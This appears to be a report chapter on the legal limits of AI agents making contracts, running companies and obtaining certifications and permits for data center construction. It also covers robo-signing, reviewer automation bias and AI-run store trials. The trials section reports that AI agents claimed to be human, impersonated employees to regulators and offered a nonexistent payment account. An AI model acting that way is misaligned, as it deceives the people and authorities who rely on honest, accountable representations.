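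Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. UETA is a model act, so it has no force until a legislature enacts it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* adopts this wording. The official comments on UETA describe a carmaker whose computer orders parts when its stock data meet preset conditions, and a supplier whose computer accepts the orders. A contract normally requires both sides to intend it. According to the comments, the intention in this case comes from "the programing and use of the machine".

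Section 9 of UETA covers attribution, the rule that treats an act by a program or employee as the act of the person or firm behind it. UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, like a fax machine, and wanted to ensure that nobody could blame the machine for an order. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers E-SIGN's similar definition broad enough to cover today's AI agents.

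These laws remove only the objection that a machine made the contract. They do not force a private company to accept an electronic signature, and UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A utility can therefore insist that a named officer sign a power contract by hand. E-SIGN also leaves in place any legal requirement beyond writing and signing, such as a rule that an engineer must check a drawing.

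E-SIGN and UETA both let a notary sign electronically, but the notary still has to identify the signer. County offices generally require notarization before they will record a deed, so when a developer buys land, a person has to appear before a notary, either in the room or by video where state law allows it.

The other party to a transaction may also be able to keep software off its website. Baker McKenzie describes an online marketplace's lawsuit against the developer of an AI agent that shopped through customers' accounts. A federal court found that the marketplace would probably win under computer-fraud laws, and was not persuaded that users' permission to enter the site automatically extended to the agent. The court's order against the agent is on hold during an appeal. If the appeals court upholds the reasoning, a company's permission might not be enough to let its agent use a supplier's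 ordering system.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), addresses AI more directly than the American statutes do. It covers systems that can act without human review, including "non-deterministic" ones, which may respond differently to the same input.

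Like section 14 of UETA, article 5 protects a contract that no human reviewed. Article 7 goes further on attribution. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A surprising order therefore stands if the seller had no reason to think it was a mistake.

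The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth has prepared its own model law to help members adopt this and other recent UN texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Companies can also write similar rules into their contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms for this purpose (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

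### An agent that orders too many transformers

Suppose a developer tells its purchasing agent to buy up to ten transformers for no more than $30 million. The agent misreads a revised site plan and orders 14 at $3 million each, for a total of $42 million. The supplier's software accepts the order, and no person at either company looks at it until the next day.

Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that software cannot be liable or enter into a contract on its own behalf, because it is not a legal entity. The supplier can claim only against the developer, not the agent.

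Section 14 of UETA stops the developer from arguing that there was no contract because nobody read the order. It is less certain that the order would be attributed to the developer. UETA's comments include the example of a computer that orders goods within parameters its owner has set, but they do not cover an agent that goes outside them, as this agent did, so a court would look to older law.

A court that treated the agent as a tool would probably hold the developer to the order. In the same way, a company that types the wrong quantity into a form usually cannot get out of the purchase by showing that it exceeded an internal budget.

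The court could instead compare the agent to a human purchasing manager. Under agency law, a manager has actual authority to do what the company has authorized, which here means placing orders of up to $30 million. A manager also has apparent authority when the company's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the manager may act. The supplier would have a strong case for apparent authority if the developer had given the agent its purchasing account and paid for an earlier $45 million order. The case would be weak if the two companies had agreed in writing that any order above $30 million needed the finance chief's signature.

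The developer ordinarily has to honor the order under either approach, but it has a much better chance of avoiding it if the supplier knew about the limit. The model law leads to a similar result, because the developer used the system and an order for 14 transformers would not look strange for a large campus. If the agent had ordered 1,400, the supplier should have suspected a mistake, and article 8 would not let it rely on the order. American contract law may also release a party from a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it.

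The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes another way to undo a transaction. Section 10 of UETA lets individuals cancel if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. But the official comments limit this right to a human being who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so a developer whose own agent made the mistake has to rely on the general law of mistake.

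The developer should also act quickly once it discovers the order. If it accepts the transformers or pays a deposit on all 14, a court may find that it ratified the purchase, meaning that it approved it after the fact. If it refuses the extra four, the supplier can resell them and claim any shortfall from the contract price. At a resale price of $2.8 million each, the claim would be $800,000 plus expenses, but in a shortage the supplier might lose nothing.

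Even when the order is binding, the companies may disagree about its terms. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, gives the example of a company's purchasing agent that places a routine order after the supplier has changed its limits on liability, when no person at the buyer has read the new wording. If the transformers arrive a year late, that wording could determine who pays for the delay. Patel recommends that companies save the exact terms in force when the agent places an order and require a person to confirm high-risk decisions.

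The developer might try to recover its loss from the AI agent's provider. Proskauer expects a court to look first at the provider's terms of service. The terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for the product's actions and required users to cover claims resulting from its use. A court may refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or extremely unfair, but a large developer would find it harder than a consumer to argue that it did not understand them.

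Blaming the software has not worked well in other settings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A California law passed in 2025 bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether it caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

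Blycha and colleagues also point out that login credentials can show that an agent had access to a system, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. They propose a registry that would link each agent to a responsible person or company. A simpler solution may be enough for a few large purchases. The developer can tell its suppliers the agent's spending limit in writing, and a supplier that receives a larger order can call the developer before accepting it.

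### Who may run a company

For contracts, then, software needs a company behind it. Company law requires some of the people who run that company to be human.

In Delaware, where most large American public companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation must be "a natural person". Directors may rely in good faith on officers, employees and outside experts, and they can also read an AI system's advice. But they have to direct the company's business themselves, and shareholders can sue them if they stop paying attention.

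Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a company needs "at least one director who is a natural person", but its other directors can be companies. Software cannot be a director because it is neither a human being nor a company. German law is stricter and requires every managing director of a GmbH, the usual form of private company, to be a natural person.

Since 18 November 2025, Britain has also required new company directors to verify their identity, for example by scanning their passport and face with a government app. Existing directors had to do so by the time of their company's next annual confirmation statement, over the following 12 months. Acting as a director without verification is an offense. A human director could still follow an AI system's instructions, but registering an invented director would be much harder.

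Delaware's rule on directors does not apply to limited liability companies, or LLCs, which developers often set up for a single project. An LLC has members, who own it, and does not need a board. Its members or managers can be other companies, and its operating agreement can set almost any process for making decisions. A parent company could therefore let software choose which bids a project LLC accepts. Wyoming goes further and explicitly lets one type of LLC be "algorithmically managed".

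### Bayern's company without members

These arrangements still leave a human being or a conventional company as the owner. In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that even the owner might be unnecessary. His method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do what a particular program decides.
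3. The person transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The program would control a legal person, the LLC, without becoming one itself. When the program decided to lease land, the LLC would sign the lease, hold the rights and owe the rent. This would give the program most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any new law.

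The method depends on whether an LLC can survive without members. Under the uniform statute that many states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because the statute does not list it among the rules that members may not alter. He also suggests that two LLCs could own each other, so that each always has a member.

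Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, disputed this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that courts would not read the statutes so literally, because legislatures had written them for businesses with human owners. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts have long accepted companies and trusts that follow instructions without an owner directing them day to day. He also argued that his critics confused what the law allows with what it ought to allow.

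The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control companies but considered it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he warned that such companies would be useful to criminals, and that states competing for incorporation fees would be slow to ban them.

Bayern has the better argument about how flexible the uniform statute is, but it rests on a reading of the text rather than a court ruling. State law also varies. In Delaware, an LLC that loses its last member dissolves unless someone takes that member's place, normally within 90 days. A lender or utility would probably not risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a company whose existence a court might deny.

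The company would also need a bank account. A federal rule in effect since 2018 requires American banks to identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing each company that opens an account. A company without members could hire a human manager to satisfy this rule, but Bayern's method was supposed to remove the need for a person.

#### Laws against AI personhood

Several states have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law also covers animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited state and local authorities from granting or recognizing AI personhood. All three laws are still in force in 2026.

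These laws do not clearly rule out Bayern's company, because the LLC is the legal person and the program only controls it. They also do not affect ordinary electronic contracts, because those bind the company that uses the software.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It had not become law at the start of 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before its session ends that December.

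#### Proposals for limited legal capacity

Other scholars would openly give AI systems some legal capacity. *Legal Personhood* (Martin, 2025) describes a proposal by Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor to first limit owners' liability to the money they have committed to an AI system. As the system made more contracts with that money, the law could gradually treat it as a separate person, much like a company. Diana Mocanu, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, would add technical certification and perhaps compulsory insurance.

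Both proposals draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner let an enslaved person use in business. People who traded with the enslaved person could make claims against the fund. In the transformer example, a system with a $30 million fund could not fully pay for a $42 million order, and the supplier would have no claim on the developer for the rest. A careful supplier would therefore ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the developer, as utilities already do with small companies.

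The proposals assume that legislatures would cap owners' liability, but American law is moving toward holding the companies behind AI responsible. A developer would also gain little, because it already has a company that can sign contracts, and neither that company nor an AI with its own legal personality could hold an engineer's license.

### Certifications that attach to a person

A company that signs a contract promises to do something and can pay if it breaks the promise. A professional certification depends on a particular person having checked the work, and the law enforces that check with penalties that can go beyond money, such as prison or the loss of a career.

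#### The engineer's seal

American states license engineers as individuals. Applicants usually need a degree, several years of experience and passing scores on two exams. An engineering firm can register to do business, but a licensed engineer has to seal the work.

The engineer must also have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which represents state licensing boards, defines this as "direct control and personal supervision". In Texas, engineers must make the engineering decisions themselves, or personally review and approve them before anyone carries them out.

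An AI system can produce structural drawings, calculate the loads and look for conflicts with the building code. The engineer does not have to repeat every calculation by hand, since the profession has relied on design software for decades. But an engineer who seals a finished design without having controlled or understood it breaks the rules, even if the design has no errors.

A state board can suspend or revoke an engineer's license. In Texas, using someone else's seal or practicing without a license is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000. If a building fails, the owner can also sue the engineer for negligence.

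#### The responsible official

The owner of a major source of air pollution needs a federal operating permit as well as permission to build. Under EPA's rules, a "responsible official" must certify the application, later reports and the plant's compliance. The official states that each document is true, accurate and complete, based on "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry".

In a corporation, the responsible official is the president, secretary, treasurer, a vice president in charge of a main business function, or someone with similar decision-making power. These officers can delegate the role to a person who runs the plant if the plant is large enough or the permitting agency agrees in advance. The paperwork for Abilene shows a similar delegation.

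The rules do not explicitly require the official to be a natural person. But the official has to hold a belief, make an inquiry and face prison for lying, which makes little sense for software. An AI system could collect the turbine data, estimate the emissions and fill in every form, but a person has to be able to say truthfully that the inquiry was reasonable.

Knowingly making a false material statement in these documents is a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison and, under the general federal limits, a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for a company. The maximum prison term and fine double for a second conviction. Someone who makes an honest mistake after a real inquiry has not committed this crime, but the company can still owe civil penalties if the plant breaks the rules.

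#### The audit report

Developers need audited accounts to borrow money and show suppliers they can pay. The law requires certain companies to have a statutory audit, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

In Britain, when a firm carries out an audit, the person in charge, known in law as the senior statutory auditor, must sign the report "in his own name" on the firm's behalf. An auditor who knowingly or recklessly includes something materially misleading, false or deceptive in the report commits a crime punishable by a fine, with no upper limit in the most serious cases. The auditor can also lose the right to practice.

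India has a similar division of work. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* that AI tools increasingly handle routine bookkeeping, such as matching bank records and preparing tax returns, while accountants check the results. They list audit sign-off among the tasks that remain human because of regulation, not because AI lacks the ability.

The United States relies less on the auditor's personal signature. For a public company, the accounting firm signs the report, and a separate public filing names the partner in charge. But the company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its financial reports. If they certify a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements, they face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million if they do so willfully.

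### What software can complete

The table applies these rules to the main steps in building a data center. "Complete" means doing, without human review, the last thing the developer's side has to do. For approvals, it means making the decision, which only the public authority or grid operator can do, through its staff or through software it has chosen to use.

| Step | Can software prepare it? | Can software complete it? | Who answers for it? |
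|---|---|---|---|
| Order for chips or transformers | Yes | Yes, if the seller accepts electronic orders | The buying company |
| Power or construction contract | Yes | Usually possible in law, but the other side may insist on an officer's signature | The companies that are parties to it |
| Land purchase | Yes | Usually not, because the deed needs notarization | Buyer and seller, and the notary for the identity check |
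| Grid request and attestation | Yes | Depends on the grid operator's rules | The applicant company, which can lose its place in the queue |
| Engineering drawings | Yes, under an engineer's control | No, a licensed engineer must seal them | The engineer and usually the engineering firm |
| Air permit certification | Yes | No, a responsible official must certify it | The official and the company |
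| Export license application | Yes | No, someone at the exporter must vouch for it | The exporter and the person who vouches |
| Zoning, permit or grid approval | Yes, the application | No, the applicant's software cannot grant it | The authority or grid operator for its decision, the applicant for its statements |
| Service as a company director | Yes, the board papers | No, in a Delaware corporation or as a British company's only director | The director |
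| Statutory audit | Yes, much of the checking | No | The audit firm and, in Britain, the person who signs |

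## AI systems acting through human signatories

Where the law requires a person to take a step, an AI system can still do nearly all the work leading up to it. The company then needs a human signatory, whose role in the decision depends on how the company organizes the work.

### Three lawful arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, an executive reviews each document before signing it. Suppose an AI system negotiates a 500-megawatt electricity contract and gives the finance chief the contract, a summary and two competing offers. She decides whether to sign, but the system has chosen which offers she sees and what the summary leaves out. The company is liable under the contract, and she is normally personally liable only for facts she certifies herself, such as those in an air permit application. She might refuse to sign because the exit fee is too high, or because nobody can show her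 evidence for a statement she must certify.

An executive can also sign routinely under a standing policy. A board might tell its treasurer to sign any equipment order under $5 million once the AI system confirms that the price is within budget and the supplier has passed a credit check. The system then decides individual orders under the board's policy, and the treasurer has little to decide unless an order looks wrong. This is lawful for purchases, but not for a certification that requires the signer to have checked something.

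The company pays for any bad orders, and shareholders may sue directors who never asked whether the policy worked. The treasurer would refuse an order that fell outside the policy, and might stop signing any orders after finding a few mistakes.

A company can let an AI system set its strategy, including where to build, how much to borrow and which chips to buy. The officers adopt the system's plans but keep the formal power to reject them or switch it off. In practice, the system makes the decisions unless someone objects, but the company and its directors remain liable.

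The directors would have good reason to object to a plan that might bankrupt the company or break the law. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director who deploys an agent that may act unpredictably must limit its authority and keep a way to revoke it. They note that Australian law protects directors' business judgments only if the directors informed themselves first. A director in Australia who approved a $10 billion plan without reading it would have a weak defense if the plan failed.

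### The robo-signing affair

If every important document needs a human signature, the number of people available to sign could limit how fast a company grows. But in the American mortgage industry around 2010, the need for a signature alone did little to slow companies down.

In many states, lenders have to go to court to foreclose on a house (take and sell it because the owner has stopped paying). They support their claims with affidavits, written statements that a person swears are true. At the lender GMAC Mortgage, a team of 14 prepared affidavits and other documents for one man, Jeffrey Stephan, to sign.

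In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken on 7 June, Stephan told a homeowner's lawyer under oath that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and might have signed 10,000 the previous December. About 400 reached him each day, which left an average of 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He estimated that one common type of affidavit took him five to ten minutes, but he cannot have spent that long on every document, because 400 at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours.

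Stephan compared the sums in each affidavit with GMAC's computer records and checked the borrower's name. He did not read every paragraph or look at the attached exhibits, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest was true. He did not appear before the notary, because his staff had the papers notarized after he signed them. His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following GMAC's policy.

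The lawyer, Thomas Cox, was retired and representing the homeowner for free. According to the ABA Journal, he became suspicious when he saw several documents with Stephan's signature. His discovery helped halt foreclosures in 23 states. Lawyers in Florida had obtained similar testimony from Stephan six months earlier.

Other lenders worked the same way. The news outlet ProPublica collected testimony from several signers, including Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank, who spent no more than 30 seconds on each document. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge." The attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation. The banks promised to fix their procedures but maintained that nobody had wrongly lost a home.

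That defense did not end the case, because swearing to unread facts and signing without the notary present were violations in themselves, even when the borrower owed the money. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) announced a settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments. Oklahoma was the only state that did not join, according to the law firm Dykema's summary, *Justice Department Claims $25 Billion Foreclosure Settlement Reached with Largest Mortgage Servicers*. The servicers also had to follow new standards meant to end these signing practices, which had become known as robo-signing.

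The $25 billion settlement covered other abuses in the handling of loans as well as the signing of unread documents. Much of it was relief for borrowers who were struggling to pay. *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal* (Kim, 2012) reported that about 750,000 borrowers were to share $1.5 billion in payments, an average of $2,000 each.

The penalty also came late. Stephan had held his signing authority for about two years when Cox questioned him. ProPublica later found that GMAC was still relying on documents he had signed.

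### How much one officer can review

An officer who spent 2,000 hours a year only on signing could sign 120,000 documents with one minute of review each, or 1,000 with two hours each. Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or 72,000 to 96,000 a year, which is much closer to the one-minute rate.

Even two hours of review per document would not delay a large data center for long. Suppose a campus the size of the one in Abilene needed 5,000 documents reviewed this carefully, which is a guess on the high side. Five officers could finish them in a year. If each officer cost the company $500,000, the total of $2.5 million would be less than 0.01 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the finished Abilene campus.

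Two hours is far too short for some documents. A 15-year power contract can take lawyers weeks to check, and an engineer has to supervise a design as it develops. Licensed engineers also take years to train. A company building ten campuses at once could therefore run short of engineers long before it ran short of executives to sign contracts.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human checking to become the main limit on economic growth. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time, so the gap widens between what AI systems can produce and what people can afford to check.

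They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing junior jobs, which AI takes over first, while senior experts help to train the systems that replace them. Companies then find it profitable to use AI output that nobody has checked. Using a second AI system to check the first may give false confidence, because both can miss the same errors.

This is an economic model rather than a measurement. It applies better to a data center project's thousands of small orders, invoices and routine forms, where two hours of an executive's time could cost more than the mistake it prevents. It applies less well to the few decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, because the owner can easily afford to have people study them.

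### Trials of AI-run businesses

The best-known trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. In 2025, it worked with the AI developer Anthropic to have an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). *Wall Street Journal* reporters later manipulated another machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

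#### The store in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and the interior design, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people.

SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders helped with signing the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and that Luna, the AI agent running the shop, sometimes struggled with permits. Luna also failed to tell applicants at the outset that their only boss would be an AI, and mistakenly scheduled no one for the opening day.

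Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's trials as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), but the company formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, says the agent makes most decisions without human input but turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. The shop is a small example of a business where AI sets the strategy and people keep the formal powers. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the agent decided to fire an employee in August.

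After four months the store was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for that period would be $30,000, so if the loss includes rent, about half of it came from a lease the founders had signed. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It also offered an employee a pay advance through a Venmo account it did not have. Petersson concluded that businesses should not give AI full control.

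#### The café in Stockholm

A second agent, Mona, uses Google's Gemini model and has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. It arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. These steps required a legal person. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website lists a company, Vectorview AB, as its operator.

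Whether an AI system needs a human signatory can depend on how an application form checks identity. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the police service for seating permits did not require BankID, a Swedish system that confirms a person's identity online. Mona could therefore apply without a human signatory. The police review was still a check on the application. Mona attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision before they granted the permit.

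Mona was much worse at running the café from day to day. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, for making it lose track of earlier orders. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Similar deception of signatories or public registries would defeat the purpose of requiring a responsible person.

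Some of the early spending was on setting up the café, but business had not improved by November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café earned.

Andon Labs benefits from the publicity, and much of the information about the trials comes from its own staff. Many new shops and cafés with human managers also lose money, so the losses do not show how an AI manager compares with a person. The trials do show that an agent can hire people and arrange simple contracts when a company backs it. Neither business had to negotiate anything as complicated as a power contract, and the founders helped with the largest commitment, the San Francisco lease.

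### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

People caught several of Mona's mistakes because they could see the facts for themselves. The baristas knew the kitchen had no stove, and when Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, they said the eggs would probably explode. But the eggs had already arrived. Mona also sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders.

Willison, a software developer, considers it unethical to waste the time of suppliers and police officers who never agreed to take part. He wants the operators to approve any action that affects outsiders before the agent takes it. This would help only if the operators noticed the agent's mistakes, and experiments in other fields suggest they might not.

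In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggested one was correct, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from about 82 to 45 percent. All of the radiologists had the X-ray and the training to read it, but many still followed the wrong suggestion.

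In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer signed a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. He had not checked the research, which a colleague had done. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Both examples are three years old, and AI systems have since improved. Better systems will make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may also become less careful, because someone who has found nothing wrong in 500 documents will probably read the next one faster. A finance chief who spends a week on a single power contract may do better than the radiologists, especially if an outside lawyer checks the contract without seeing the AI system's summary.

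### Formality or real check

People who expect human signatories to become a formality can cite Stephan's case. He received no bonus for speed and had no obvious wish to deceive anyone. GMAC gave him three days of training and folders of documents, and he signed them. A company whose AI system rarely makes mistakes would have even less reason to pay for slow review, particularly if its competitors had stopped paying for it.

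The power to refuse is also weaker when a company can replace the person who refuses. If a treasurer will not sign an order, the board can authorize someone else. A refusal is harder to get around when few people are qualified to take over, or when the next person would face the same penalty. If an engineer declines to seal an unsafe design, for example, the company cannot ask a junior employee to seal it instead.

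When Cotra and Lee discussed AI systems directing people through earpieces, Lee doubted that people would tolerate it, and hoped they wouldn't. Office workers might accept a milder version more readily, because an AI system's instructions would reach them as ordinary company policy.

The main argument that human signatories provide a real check is that they are liable for what they sign. A person who can go to prison for a false permit certification has a strong reason to ask questions, whatever the company's policy. Directors cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant either. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organizations already use AI agents without approval, and argue that directors ought to know about the harm this can cause. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate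 safeguards.

Texas now asks data center developers to disclose their owners, which makes it easier to find the people and companies responsible. But even a complete list of owners does not show who makes the decisions, because it would be the same whether the directors or an AI system chose the site.

Liability probably works best for documents that few people sign and many others examine. If an engineer seals a bad design, a plan reviewer may notice before construction starts, and the engineer's name is on every sheet. The mortgage affidavits went to busy courts in cases that many homeowners never contested, so statements that the signers had not read could go undetected for years. The same could happen with routine forms for a data center if neither the signatory nor the agency that receives them checks them. A company could test whether its signatories still read what they sign by planting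 known errors in a few documents and counting how many they catch.

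## How authorities automate, waive or halt their approvals

Authorities can use AI too, to speed up approvals. A grid operator's software could check applications in minutes, or a city's software could issue permits without a reviewer, but the approvals would still be required. Governments can also drop an approval requirement, add a new one or stop issuing approvals altogether.

### Software for grid studies

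The Midwestern grid operator MISO studies proposed power plants in groups. Engineers took nearly two years to study one large group by hand, and a software tool later reproduced the work in 10 days with largely similar results. *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation* cites these figures from a MISO presentation. In the letters, David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, urges grid operators to adopt such tools.

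The grid operator MISO uses a program called SUGAR, which builds a model of the grid from the applicants' data, finds the lines and transformers that would overload, picks upgrades according to written rules and divides the cost. Westphal (2025), in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, reports that SUGAR found more than 99 percent of the constraints that MISO's existing software had identified. Westphal is a manager at MISO, so the figure is the operator's own measurement.

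Utilities are also automating the preparation. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the service, says its AI agents cut Duke Energy's data preparation from about two weeks to hours. The agents run the simulation software the engineers already use, and the engineers make all final decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. The two companies want to extend the agents to studies of large loads such as data centers.

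PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to check applications for missing or inconsistent information. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article that Google paid for, claims that HyperQ reads applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, a job that normally takes weeks. It also says the documents often need handwritten signatures, so the software has to check that a person has signed.

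PJM has not yet confirmed the saving. In *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted into First Cycle* (2026), it promised to evaluate HyperQ while processing those projects. As a baseline, PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives averages of 120, 183 and 152 days for the three rounds of system impact studies in an earlier group.

### PermitAI and instant permits

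The US Energy Department funds PermitAI, a set of tools for federal environmental reviews under NEPA. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) develops the tools and has tested them with federal staff. PNNL's *PermitAI* reports time savings of about 50 percent in searching old reviews and 94 percent in sorting public comments.

Much less time was saved in writing the review. PNNL and OpenAI tested whether AI coding agents could draft sections of environmental impact statements, using 102 cases from published statements. Nineteen experts judged that the agents could cut drafting time by up to about 15 percent. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) notes that the systems still need human oversight. The estimate covers only drafting, while field studies, consultation and revision account for most of the years an impact statement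 can take.

Some cities already let software issue permits. In 2025, Bakersfield, California, adopted a platform from Symbium for rooftop solar, electrical panel upgrades, home car chargers and new roofs. Phil Burns, the city's development services director, says in Lorinc's *AI is shaking up local permitting processes* that staff used to spend 30 to 60 minutes on each review and applicants waited a day or two. He calls the new process instantaneous, though the city manager told KERO, a local television station, that "instant" means 10 to 15 minutes.

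Symbium's developers translated the building rules into code that always gives the same answer for the same facts, so it does not rely on a language model's judgment. This works because the projects are simple and similar. The City of Burbank's *Instant Residential Solar Permits* limits the service to single-family homes and systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts, less than half the power that one of Nvidia's server racks draws. Anything larger goes to ordinary plan review.

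Bakersfield next wants to automate its backyard cottage permits, which now take three to four months. A data center's drawings are much harder to check. Ben Coorey, founder of the permitting software company Archistar, told Lorinc that software can check anything measurable, but officials should still make the subjective judgments.

### Why faster studies may not bring faster decisions

MISO's rules allow 373 days for a group of power plants: about 100 for the first round of studies, 105 for the second, 60 for the third and 108 to negotiate agreements. MISO has used SUGAR mainly in the first round. Even if that round took no time, 273 days would remain.

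Westphal reports that a group takes three to four years in practice. Developers drop out late, when they see what the upgrades will cost, so MISO has to repeat studies for those who remain. Faster software shortens each repeat study, but developers still need time to decide whether to stay, and their decisions change the next study.

RTO Insider's *MISO’s 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again* (2026) reports that two study cycles were late while the grid operator worked to produce results with its new automated process, and its *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again* (2026) reports further delays. New systems often cause problems at first, so these delays do not prove that automation will fail. Bakersfield's processing times also rose when it moved from paper to digital forms in 2023, because staff had to learn the technology and enter data.

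SPP has had more success. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) found in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* that SPP had studied 340 gigawatts in two years, helped by automation and a more efficient process. Advanced Energy United, the clean energy trade group that commissioned the report, saw no evidence yet that operators across the country were processing requests more quickly, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*.

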